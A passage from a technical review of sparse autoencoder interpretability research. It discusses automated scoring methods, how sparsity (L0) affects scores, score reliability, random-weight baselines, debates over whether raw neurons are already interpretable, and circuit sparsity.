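The benchmark scores a sample of 1,000 live latents from each autoencoder, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The procedure has five steps:

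1. Run the language model under study on two million tokens of text, split into passages of 128 tokens, and record where the latent fires.
2. Select the passages with the strongest firings, plus others chosen at random with a probability proportional to their activity. Mark the tokens on which the latent fires.
3. Ask GPT-4o-mini to describe what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give GPT-4o-mini this description and a shuffled set of unmarked passages, and ask which ones would activate the latent.
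5. Calculate the share of correct answers.

For example, suppose the description is "storms and severe weather" and there are 20 test passages, 10 of which activate the latent. The judge picks out 8 of those 10 but misses two about delayed flights. It correctly rejects 9 of the other 10 but is fooled by "a storm of protest". The score is

(8 + 9) / 20 = 0.85

A broader description, "weather", might match all 10 active passages but also wrongly match 4 of the others, for a score of 0.80. The score therefore depends on the description and the judge as well as the latent.

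Accuracy also depends on the mix of passages. If only 5 of the 20 passages were active, a judge who always answered "no" would score 0.75 without reading the description. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging accuracy on active passages with accuracy on inactive ones. It is 0.85 for the first judge with either mix, and 0.5 for anyone who always gives the same answer.

Researchers call this test detection. Two other common tests use individual tokens. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and its real activity. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. Scores from different tests are not comparable. For example, a score of 0.5 is a moderate correlation in simulation but chance in a balanced detection test.

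### Scores at different values of L0

Karvonen and colleagues scored autoencoders with L0 values from 20 to 1,000 and concluded that a lower L0 "often helps" human interpretability. The scoring was automated and no people took part in the test, but they cite work by Paulo and colleagues in which automated judgements correlated with those of people.

The test itself may change with L0. Each latent gets 14 test passages: two with its strongest firings, two chosen in proportion to activity, and ten chosen at random. A latent that fires often will fire somewhere in many of the random passages. The table shows how large this effect could be for a dictionary of 65,536 latents, assuming they all fire independently at the average rate and any firing makes a passage count as active.

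| Mean L0 | Average firing rate | Random passages with a firing, out of 10 | Best score from always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.4 | 69% |
| 200 | 0.31% | 3.2 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1.53% | 8.6 | 90% |

A judge that recognises half of the active passages and rejects 90% of the inactive ones would score 0.77 at an L0 of 20 but 0.69 at an L0 of 200, even if the descriptions were equally good. The real effect is probably smaller, because firings cluster together and most latents fire less often than the average. Balanced accuracy would remove most of the effect.

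Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) give a clearer comparison in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*. They used the same detection test on dictionaries of 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained with k = 128 tended to score lower than those trained with k = 32, which agrees with the benchmark.

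They also trained a single autoencoder for every k up to 128 at once. If x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j most active latents, the loss is the average error over all these reconstructions:

L = (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖²) / 128

An ordinary TopK autoencoder with k = 128 can spread a feature over many latents, because only the complete sum has to be accurate. A different loss also requires a good reconstruction from the most active latent alone, from the top two, and so on. An autoencoder trained with this loss scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, and its reconstructions matched or beat those of separately trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at each setting.

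So a higher L0 does not necessarily lower the score. The ordinary autoencoders with k = 128 may have scored worse because training at that setting produced a different dictionary, rather than because more latents were active on each token. But the evidence comes from one layer of one model, and Balagansky and colleagues say that studies with people are still needed.

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, tried to measure interpretability without a language model as judge. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories, each pair on the same subject but with contrasting content. For each pair, the method averages every latent's activity over each story. The contrastive score comes from the latent whose average activity differs most between the two stories. The independence score comes from the latent whose activity on the pair differs most from its average over all pairs.

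Across 48 autoencoders, the sum of these two scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the benchmark's automated scores. Subtracting a quarter of a sparsity term that penalises denser codes raised the correlation to 0.71. This suggests that the benchmark's scores vary with L0 in a way that the stories don't capture. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of one quarter because it gave the best agreement, so 0.71 may be slightly too high.

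Their final score also falls as codes get denser, but this is not independent evidence for sparsity, because the formula subtracts density directly. Taking the maximum over latents may also raise the scores of wider dictionaries, even if their typical latent is no clearer, because a dictionary with more latents has more chances to contain one that happens to separate two stories.

### Scores that change while L0 stays the same

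Two studies trained autoencoders with different losses at the same L0 and found that their interpretability scores differed, which suggests that sparsity is not the only factor that affects the scores.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to stop latents from combining several concepts. In earlier work by Bussmann and colleagues, for example, a latent for Einstein split into parts for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson trained a second, smaller autoencoder to rebuild the dictionary directions of the first. A direction that is easy to rebuild from a few shared parts may be a blend, so the loss penalises the first autoencoder for such directions.

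On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64, the penalty raised the average fuzzing score from 0.230 to 0.248. In this version of fuzzing, the judge tries to tell real examples from altered ones, and a score of 0 is chance. Levinson matched 20,456 latents from the penalised autoencoder with similar ones from an ordinary autoencoder. Across that many pairs, random variation between latents is very unlikely to explain the average gain, but the gain is small. Only 51.6% of the pairs favoured the penalised autoencoder, and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.31, roughly 18 times the average gain. The penalty also raised the reconstruction error by 9%.

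The individual examples are more of a problem for the score than for the method. In the ordinary autoencoder, one latent responded to the word "too" in both of its senses, "excessively" and "also". The penalised autoencoder had a separate latent for each sense:

| Word | Score of the blended latent | Scores of the separate latents |
|---|---|---|
| "too" | 0.727 | 0.681, 0.174 |
| "let" | 0.641 | 0.646, 0.273, 0.497 |

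The short description "the word 'too'" predicts the blended latent very well, while the "also" sense is harder to describe and recognise. This goes against Levinson's expectation that blended latents would score poorly because no coherent description would fit them. A high score means that a description predicts where the latent fires, but the latent may still mix two meanings that the network represents separately.

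Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) made a similar comparison with images in *Beyond the Hard Budget*. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image-recognition networks. Their monosemanticity score measures the similarity between the images that most strongly activate a latent, and needs no written description. It compares the images using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each image.

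One of their two penalties applies L1 to the activity that the TopK step is about to discard. It leaves L0 at k but discourages latents from responding at all to images where they are not among the strongest. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average scores were:

| Network | Training | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Ordinary | 0.346 | 0.239 | 0.155 |
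| ViT | With L1 penalty | 0.474 | 0.309 | 0.193 |
| CLIP | Ordinary | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.424 |
| CLIP | With L1 penalty | 0.526 | 0.505 | 0.444 |
| SigLIP2 | Ordinary | 0.586 | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| SigLIP2 | With L1 penalty | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.580 |

Raising k lowered the score in every row. Going from 32 to 128 cut it by 55% for the ordinary ViT autoencoder but by only 4% for SigLIP2. The penalty raised the score at every k and barely changed reconstruction accuracy. For CLIP and SigLIP2, the score was higher at k = 64 with the penalty than at k = 32 without it.

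Jacquier and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains. However, they chose the penalty strength that most increased the same score on separate images. The score also favours latents whose images have similar embeddings, so a latent for "things that belong in a kitchen" might score poorly even though people would understand it at once.

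### Average L0 or the firing rate of each latent?

Mean L0 measures the sparsity of the whole code, but people and language models describe latents one at a time. How often a latent fires could therefore predict its interpretability score better than mean L0 does.

Dictionary width provides some indirect evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated scores generally rose as they widened dictionaries from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. At the same L0, latents in the wider dictionary fire one-sixteenth as often on average, so they can be more specific. But the wider dictionary can also have separate latents for features that the smaller one combines, so the lower firing rate may not be what raised the scores.

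The image study shows more directly how firing rates can drive a score. Jacquier and colleagues also measured purity, the share of images activating a latent that belong to its most common class. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 in each of 1,000 classes. With 8,192 latents and k = 32, the average latent fires on

50,000 × 32 / 8,192 ≈ 195 images

Even if a latent firing on 195 images covered one class perfectly, its purity could be at most 50/195, or 0.26. Each doubling of k halves this limit:

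| k | Images per latent, on average | Highest purity at that rate | ViT | ViT with L1 penalty | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 195 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 391 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 781 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The ordinary ViT results follow the limit closely, so purity would have had to fall by about this much if all the latents fired equally often. A latent for "dog" would have lower purity because it fires on many breeds, even though it would be easy to understand.

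The other two columns exceed the limit, which is possible only if some latents fire much less often than average. The L1 penalty may therefore have raised purity partly by making firing rates more unequal, with many specific latents and a few that fire very often. Similarly, the autoencoder that Balagansky and colleagues trained for every k had firing rates skewed towards low values compared with standard autoencoders, and it kept its detection score at k = 128.

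Firing rates can't fully explain the scores, which differed slightly in Levinson's comparison even though the two autoencoders had the same L0 and similar distributions of firing rates. A direct test would compare latents with equal firing rates from autoencoders with different values of L0. If their scores matched, average L0 would add little to what firing rate already predicts.

### How reliable the scores are

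A score is of little use if it changes with arbitrary choices in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same latents from the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time: the source of the text, the random selection of examples, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description.

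The intraclass correlation measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when the procedure changes, and 0 means that a latent's score under one procedure doesn't help predict its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

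| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random selection of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable test overall, but even its scores mostly changed with a new random selection of examples. The ten latents with the best detection scores in one selection overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Some of the variation between text sources may be real, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on encyclopedia articles. But simulation scores also differed between two similar collections of general web text.

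Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder did. In the simulation test on Pythia-160M, the random selection of examples explained 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder less than 7%. The main autoencoder for each language model had k = 160. The study did not treat L0 as a separate factor, so it does not show how L0 compares with the other sources of variation.

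These results cast less doubt on average scores than on scores for individual latents, because random errors mostly cancel in an average. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 1,000 latents has a standard error of about 0.005. van der Ben and colleagues found that average detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, while average simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Comparing L0 values within one benchmark is fairly safe because the procedure is the same throughout. It is much riskier to compare the average score at L0 = 50 in one paper with the average at L0 = 100 in another, or to use a single test to pick out the most interpretable latents.

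A score can be stable without measuring how well a description fits a feature. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for ways to pass these tests without using the description. He examined fuzzing tests stored on the website Neuronpedia for 500 latents from GPT-2 small. The active examples were 17-token windows cut around the strongest firing, so 91% of them had their peak on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models used in the tests averaged 0.838.

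The rule's exact score depends on how the marks are reconstructed, because the website did not store which tokens were marked. When the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880, which was not clearly better than the language models. A different rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

None of this shows that the language models used the positional clue, and they rarely chose the wrong answer in the few examples where the central mark pointed to it. Chen also ran simulation tests on passages cut at random positions, which removed the clue. A commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it received the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it received descriptions of other latents. The descriptions therefore carry information about the latents, and mismatched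 descriptions provide a useful baseline.

The detection test in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues shows passages without marks, so marks can't provide clues. The benchmark's main evidence on L0 therefore avoids that problem, though the share of active passages can still affect it.

### The weak firings that most tests miss

Word intrusion uses a unit's top four words, and the raters of Gated latents mainly judged the strongest firings. Automated tests include some weaker ones, but often not many. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 passages. In 100 of them it has an activity of 10 and responds to storms. In the other 900 it has an activity of 0.5 and no clear pattern. Nine firings out of ten are then unexplained. But if the test selects passages in proportion to activity, the chance of picking a storm passage is

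(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 900 × 0.5) = 69%

If a test includes two such passages, there is a 48% chance that both are about storms. The two passages with the strongest firings are certainly about storms. Almost half of the tests would therefore include no weak firings, unless one turned up among the random passages.

Weak firings seem to be less consistent. Jacquier and colleagues recalculated purity, weighting each image by the latent's activity. For the ordinary ViT autoencoder, this raised purity from 0.244 to 0.417 with k = 32 and from 0.065 to 0.224 with k = 128, so strong firings were much more likely to come from a single class. This fits the earlier observations of SoLU models and the Sparse Transformer, in which weak firings were sometimes largely unrelated to a neuron's main concept.

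Which firings a test includes matters when comparing values of L0. Raising k in a trained TopK autoencoder keeps the strongest latents for each token and adds weaker ones. If the test rarely includes the added firings, the score can stay level even when those firings are hard to interpret. This may partly explain the steady scores of the autoencoder trained for every k. Reporting scores separately for weak, medium and strong firings would show whether it does.

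### Separating sparsity from what changes with it

Training at a lower L0 reduces the number of latents active on each token, but it also changes the dictionary and how often and how strongly each latent fires. Any of these changes could raise the automated scores. The equal-width comparison of sparse and dense models described earlier comes closer to isolating sparsity, but its score has the same weaknesses as the others.

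A lower L0 can also raise the score while making a latent less faithful to the network's features, most clearly through feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of India and Asia, where the specific concept implies the general one. Suppose the Asia latent no longer fires on India because a separate latent fires instead. "Places in Asia" still describes the Asia latent's remaining firings well. If 1% of random passages mention India and no other place in Asia, a test with ten random passages will include such a passage only about a tenth of the time, and the expected loss of accuracy is less than one percentage point. But a person who relied on the description would wrongly expect the latent to fire on every text that mentions only India.

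These scores rate latents individually, so they don't measure another benefit of sparsity. To understand an activation vector, someone has to read the descriptions of all its active latents. If each description has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 52% for a code with 32 active latents and 8% for one with 128. The sparser code is easier to check even if its latents score no higher, provided it doesn't leave out activity that matters.

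## Comparisons with random baselines and with methods that need no sparsity

A high interpretability score is evidence that an autoencoder has found features only if an autoencoder that found none would score lower. Researchers can check this with a null control, in which they replace part of the system with random numbers and repeat the test. Suppose a trained autoencoder scores 0.90 on a test where guessing scores 0.50, and a partly random one scores 0.87. Learning the randomised part then added only 0.03 of the trained autoencoder's 0.40 advantage over guessing.

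A random baseline tests only the part that is randomized. Automated interpretability scores, for instance, depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so an autoencoder with a normal encoder could score well even if its dictionary directions were random.

### Autoencoders with frozen random weights

Korznikov and colleagues followed their synthetic experiment with three null controls on real language models. Each control starts from random weights and keeps some of them fixed, or nearly fixed, during training:

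- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting position.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent reads a fixed random direction. Training can adjust only the threshold at which the latent fires and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

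They trained these controls and ordinary autoencoders on two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. L0 ranged from 80 to 320.

Besides reconstruction and automated interpretability, they ran two practical tests, sparse probing and causal editing. Their sparse probing test predicts whether a text has a labelled concept from the latents that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Causal editing replaces the values of some latents for one word with their values for another. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still predicts that people in Paris speak French. The editing score averages how well edits change the target fact and how well they leave other facts unchanged.

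The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything. The results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, were:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
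|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close on probing but did badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Even the version of the frozen decoder in the table was not entirely random, because its directions were sampled to match the overall spread of real activations.

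These figures are averages over three training runs. The interpretability scores and the comparison across values of L0 come from single runs, so small differences in those results could be chance. Korznikov and colleagues also tested every baseline, including some with a less favourable random start, for statistical significance. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" the trained autoencoder is therefore too strong, but the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if the tests measured feature discovery.

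The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 for interpretability (0.88 in the body of the paper), but its encoder was trained normally, which makes the score less surprising. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained latents averaged 0.90. The score therefore distinguishes learned firing patterns from random ones, at least on average.

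Still, a surprising number of random firing patterns were easy to describe. With 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens. Tokens used in similar ways tend to have similar activation vectors, so the few tokens that lie furthest along a random direction will often have something in common. A language model can find a description for them, even though nothing in training made the latent respond to that concept. High sparsity may contribute, since a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens would respond to many more kinds of text.

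Korznikov and colleagues point out another weakness of probing. The test uses the best latent out of tens of thousands, and in a set that large some will track a concept by chance, even when the latents are 73,728 random directions in a frozen encoder.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The editing result depends on how random the soft-frozen directions are. Korznikov and colleagues regard them as nearly random, and calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵.

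But a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction, training can reach

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to r. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to r, so training can turn a latent until its similarity to a chosen feature is about 0.6. Two random directions typically overlap by only 0.02. An edit of size 1 to such a latent moves the activation vector by 0.6 along the feature and by 0.8 along a random direction that may have little effect on later layers.

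Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table compares those results with those of the trained autoencoder and a frozen decoder with the same kind of random initialization. The second column follows from the formula above.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Similarity to a feature within reach | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
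| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | near 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts but fails to change the target. The editing score's margin over this baseline falls only from 0.22 to 0.18 when training can turn each direction by just 18 degrees, but it drops to 0.06 when the directions can't move. So a small amount of learning in the decoder seems to be enough for editing, but some is necessary. This supports the claim that good editing doesn't require accurate feature directions, but not the stronger claim that random directions are enough.

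The same reference point makes the editing results uninformative at layer 19 of Gemma, where trained autoencoders scored 0.51, and in Llama, where they scored 0.53. One baseline in Llama failed completely: it explained no variance and its probing accuracy was at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485. Trained autoencoders barely beat this failed baseline, so other baselines can easily score close to them.

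### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) whose weights were still at their random initial values, so the transformers had learned nothing about language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report in their survey that average scores were similar for random and trained transformers in several of the settings tested.

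A random transformer has no learned features to find, so this result looks worse for sparse autoencoders than the one with frozen weights. But the transformer still receives real text. It gives each token in its vocabulary a random vector, and the first-layer activation for a token is almost entirely that vector. An autoencoder with enough latents could assign one to each common token. The latent for "storm" would fire only on "storm", and the description "the word 'storm'" would get a perfect score.

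That latent is easy to understand and corresponds to something in the activations, but it provides no information about what a model learns in training. Its high score correctly measures how well the description predicts when the latent fires, and is misleading only when treated as evidence of learned computation.

Heap and colleagues similarly think that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but that average scores are often not enough to show whether an autoencoder has found them. They also suggest that text is already sparse in the relevant sense and that random layers largely preserve this structure.

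Lamsiyah and colleagues also interpret the result as showing a limitation of the metrics. They note that randomising the autoencoder and randomising the language model test different sources of apparent interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the frozen baselines alongside any new design and examining the gap between them separately for each test.

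Harder tests might widen the gaps. In the interpretability test of Korznikov and colleagues, half of the 100 passages for each latent activate it and the other half are random passages that don't. Suppose a latent fires on prices and football scores but not on dates. The description "numbers" would score well because it separates the active passages from most random text, but it would fail if the inactive passages were full of dates. Lamsiyah and colleagues count tests with such near misses as stronger evidence for a description than tests on ordinary unseen examples. Near misses should lower the score of a random latent with a vague theme more than the score of a latent that matches a feature.

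Neither control shows that sparsity is unnecessary, since the frozen baselines were as sparse as the autoencoders they were compared with. In the probing test, the gaps between them ranged from 0.001 to 0.07 across L0 values from 80 to 320, so making the code sparser within that range did not clearly separate learned latents from random ones. Testing directly what sparsity contributes would require another baseline with a dense code. The controls do weaken a common argument for sparse codes, namely that good scores show sparsity led training to the network's own features.

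### Reading the network's own neurons

If sparse autoencoders are meant to replace unreadable neurons with readable latents, the obvious comparison is with the neurons themselves. Most of the field gave up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote a 2020 paper that presented a neuron responding to both cat faces and car fronts as a standard example of polysemanticity.

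He now thinks that this neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. These cases matter because they don't follow from the description "cats and cars." A 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

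Cammarata argues more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation. He proposes "recursive generalization" instead, in which a neuron starts by detecting one concept and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he counts 99–100% as easily interpretable in the improved one.

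For language models, he gives these estimates:

| Study | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | About 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| Re-examination, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | About 70% of neurons have one main meaning |
| Preliminary audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

A neuron's activity in Qwen3-32B can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. The same neuron can respond to different things at each pole.

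The second row comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which says Cammarata used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, a minor concern compared with how "one main meaning" is defined. The first two rows cover the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come entirely from better tools and different criteria. The newsletter thezvi similarly says the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

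Cammarata notes in a footnote that the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on how far the analysis goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Weak activations tend to add related topics. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, but this figure counts strong activations and rests on small samples. He regards a single score as a rough guide and says he kept it partly because early readers wanted a number.

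The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B audit as preliminary. A companion paper is promised, with more detail and similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters. That paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* covered the debate. Until it does, other researchers can't check how the audit's neurons were chosen or how its criteria were applied.

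### Does one job mean one concept?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, this is because he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and because several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The "do it yourself" neuron fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself". Its history connects the two, so Cammarata would count the second as an offshoot of the first. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata writes that we should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings". Under the definition used for sparse autoencoders, the "do it yourself" neuron would be polysemantic. Someone who knew only the description "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself",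 and an automated interpretability test would count the missed prediction as an error.

The two sides partly agree about the neurons but disagree about what to call them. In practice, it matters whether the grouping is predictable. A researcher who sees one of a neuron's meanings can guess where to look for the others if the meanings are always related, but still has to find each one separately if the relation is only visible afterwards.

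In another of his examples, also quoted by the newsletter, a neuron in a large language model fired mainly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed "pr" words there too. This explanation is convincing because decoding gives the same answer whatever the researcher hopes to find. Many other groupings depend more on judgement, and a capable language model can find a common theme in almost any set of examples.

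A null control would help here too. Researchers could combine the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons, present them as one neuron, and use the same tools to count its jobs. The estimate of 90% would be much more convincing if the tools found one main job in 5% of these mixtures than if they found one in 60%.

Sparse autoencoder latents can also fire on unrelated text. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a latent that seemed to stand for God but could also fire on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. A fair comparison would use the same definition of a single concept for neurons and latents from the same layer, over the same range of activation strengths.

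According to the Hindustan Times article, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they know all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a different and dangerous role when it fires together with some unrelated neuron. Even on Cammarata's figures, the gaps are large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so a gap of 2–4% is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

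Others doubt that labels for neurons amount to understanding. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the reactions of two researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. This doesn't directly contradict the 90% figure, because someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how millions of neurons together produce an answer.

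### Few neurons per behaviour, many per token

In his essay, Cammarata challenges the need for a separately trained sparse code, but his method still depends on sparsity. He judges a neuron by its strong activations, which, much like applying a threshold, ignores the many tokens on which the neuron is weakly active. If 90% of neurons do have one main function, that would be partly because each responds strongly to only a few kinds of text. He himself says that a neuron's natural sparsity should be trusted.

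Neurons that each fire on a small share of inputs can still be active in large numbers. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post on Gemma 2 2B, reports that neurons fire above a threshold on 10–25% of inputs. Each MLP layer in this model has 9,216 neurons, so its mean L0, which is the sum of the firing rates, would be about 920 to 2,300. A typical sparse autoencoder has 20 to 200 active latents. If 10% of the active neurons had no single clear function, each layer would have at least 90 such neurons active per token, on average.

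Far fewer neurons may matter for a particular behaviour. The forum post's author found small sets of neurons with large, reproducible effects on the model's answers, and is "reasonably confident" that dense models contain such sets. The author is less sure how general they are, and could often describe a neuron's role, such as helping to select the answer, but not match the neuron to a clean concept.

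Arora, Wu and colleagues conclude in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs", and they use these neurons to trace circuits without training an autoencoder. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that require identifying a city's state and then naming that state's capital, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, and changing the activity of these neurons changed the answer.

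Sparsity here means that explaining a behaviour takes few entries of the activation vector. The vector can have thousands of non-zero entries while only 100 of them matter for choosing between "is" and "are". If this result holds more widely, a researcher with a specific behaviour to explain may gain little from a sparse autoencoder, and working without one would avoid having to train it and the reconstruction error it introduces.

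The case for a sparse code is stronger when researchers want to know what a model represents on a given token, rather than explain a particular behaviour. They then have no task to help them rule out most of the active neurons, so it matters whether they have to interpret 100 latents or 1,000 neurons. The neuron results also cover only MLP layers. Individual entries in the residual stream have no special status, so researchers still need some way to choose directions there, such as looking for ones that give a sparse code.

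## Which level of sparsity works best on practical tasks

At an L0 of 100, meaning 100 active latents per token, a 200-token prompt has 20,000 activations in a single layer, and reading them at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours. An L0 of 20 would cut this to about 11 hours, which is still far too long for one prompt. Many of the activations belong to the same latents, so there are fewer descriptions to look up, but a description doesn't show what a latent contributed on a particular token.

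To make a code practical to inspect, researchers therefore need a way to pick out the latents that matter, in addition to sparsity. The best L0 depends on what they want to do with those latents.

### Ranking latents by their effect

One way to shorten the list is to rank latents by their causal effect on a behaviour. The first step is to choose a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The effect of an active latent is the change in m when its activity is set to zero. Testing 20,000 entries separately would take 20,000 runs of the model, but gradients give an estimate for all of them at once:

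change in m ≈ −cⱼ × (slope of m with respect to cⱼ)

Suppose one latent has an activity of 8 and a slope of 0.01, and another has an activity of 0.5 and a slope of 2. Removing the first lowers m by about 0.08, and removing the second lowers it by about 1. Reading only the most active latents would therefore miss the second, even though it matters far more. The estimate assumes the effect is linear, which can be wrong for large changes, so deleting the latents with the largest estimated effects and rerunning the model is a useful check.

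In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) build circuits from latents that causally affect a behaviour. They argue that earlier circuits, made of attention heads or neurons, were unsuitable for many uses because their parts were polysemantic and hard to interpret.

It is less clear that latents make circuits much smaller. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 ordinary neurons to control subject–verb agreement. The circuits in the Sparse Transformer had a median of 12 neurons, although that model was tiny. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues treat 20 latents as a practical number to inspect by hand.

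Lowering L0 may concentrate an effect in fewer latents, but it also moves more of the effect into the reconstruction error, which has no description. A short list of latents is therefore informative only if it is reported with the share of the effect it explains.

### How the best L0 changes with the task

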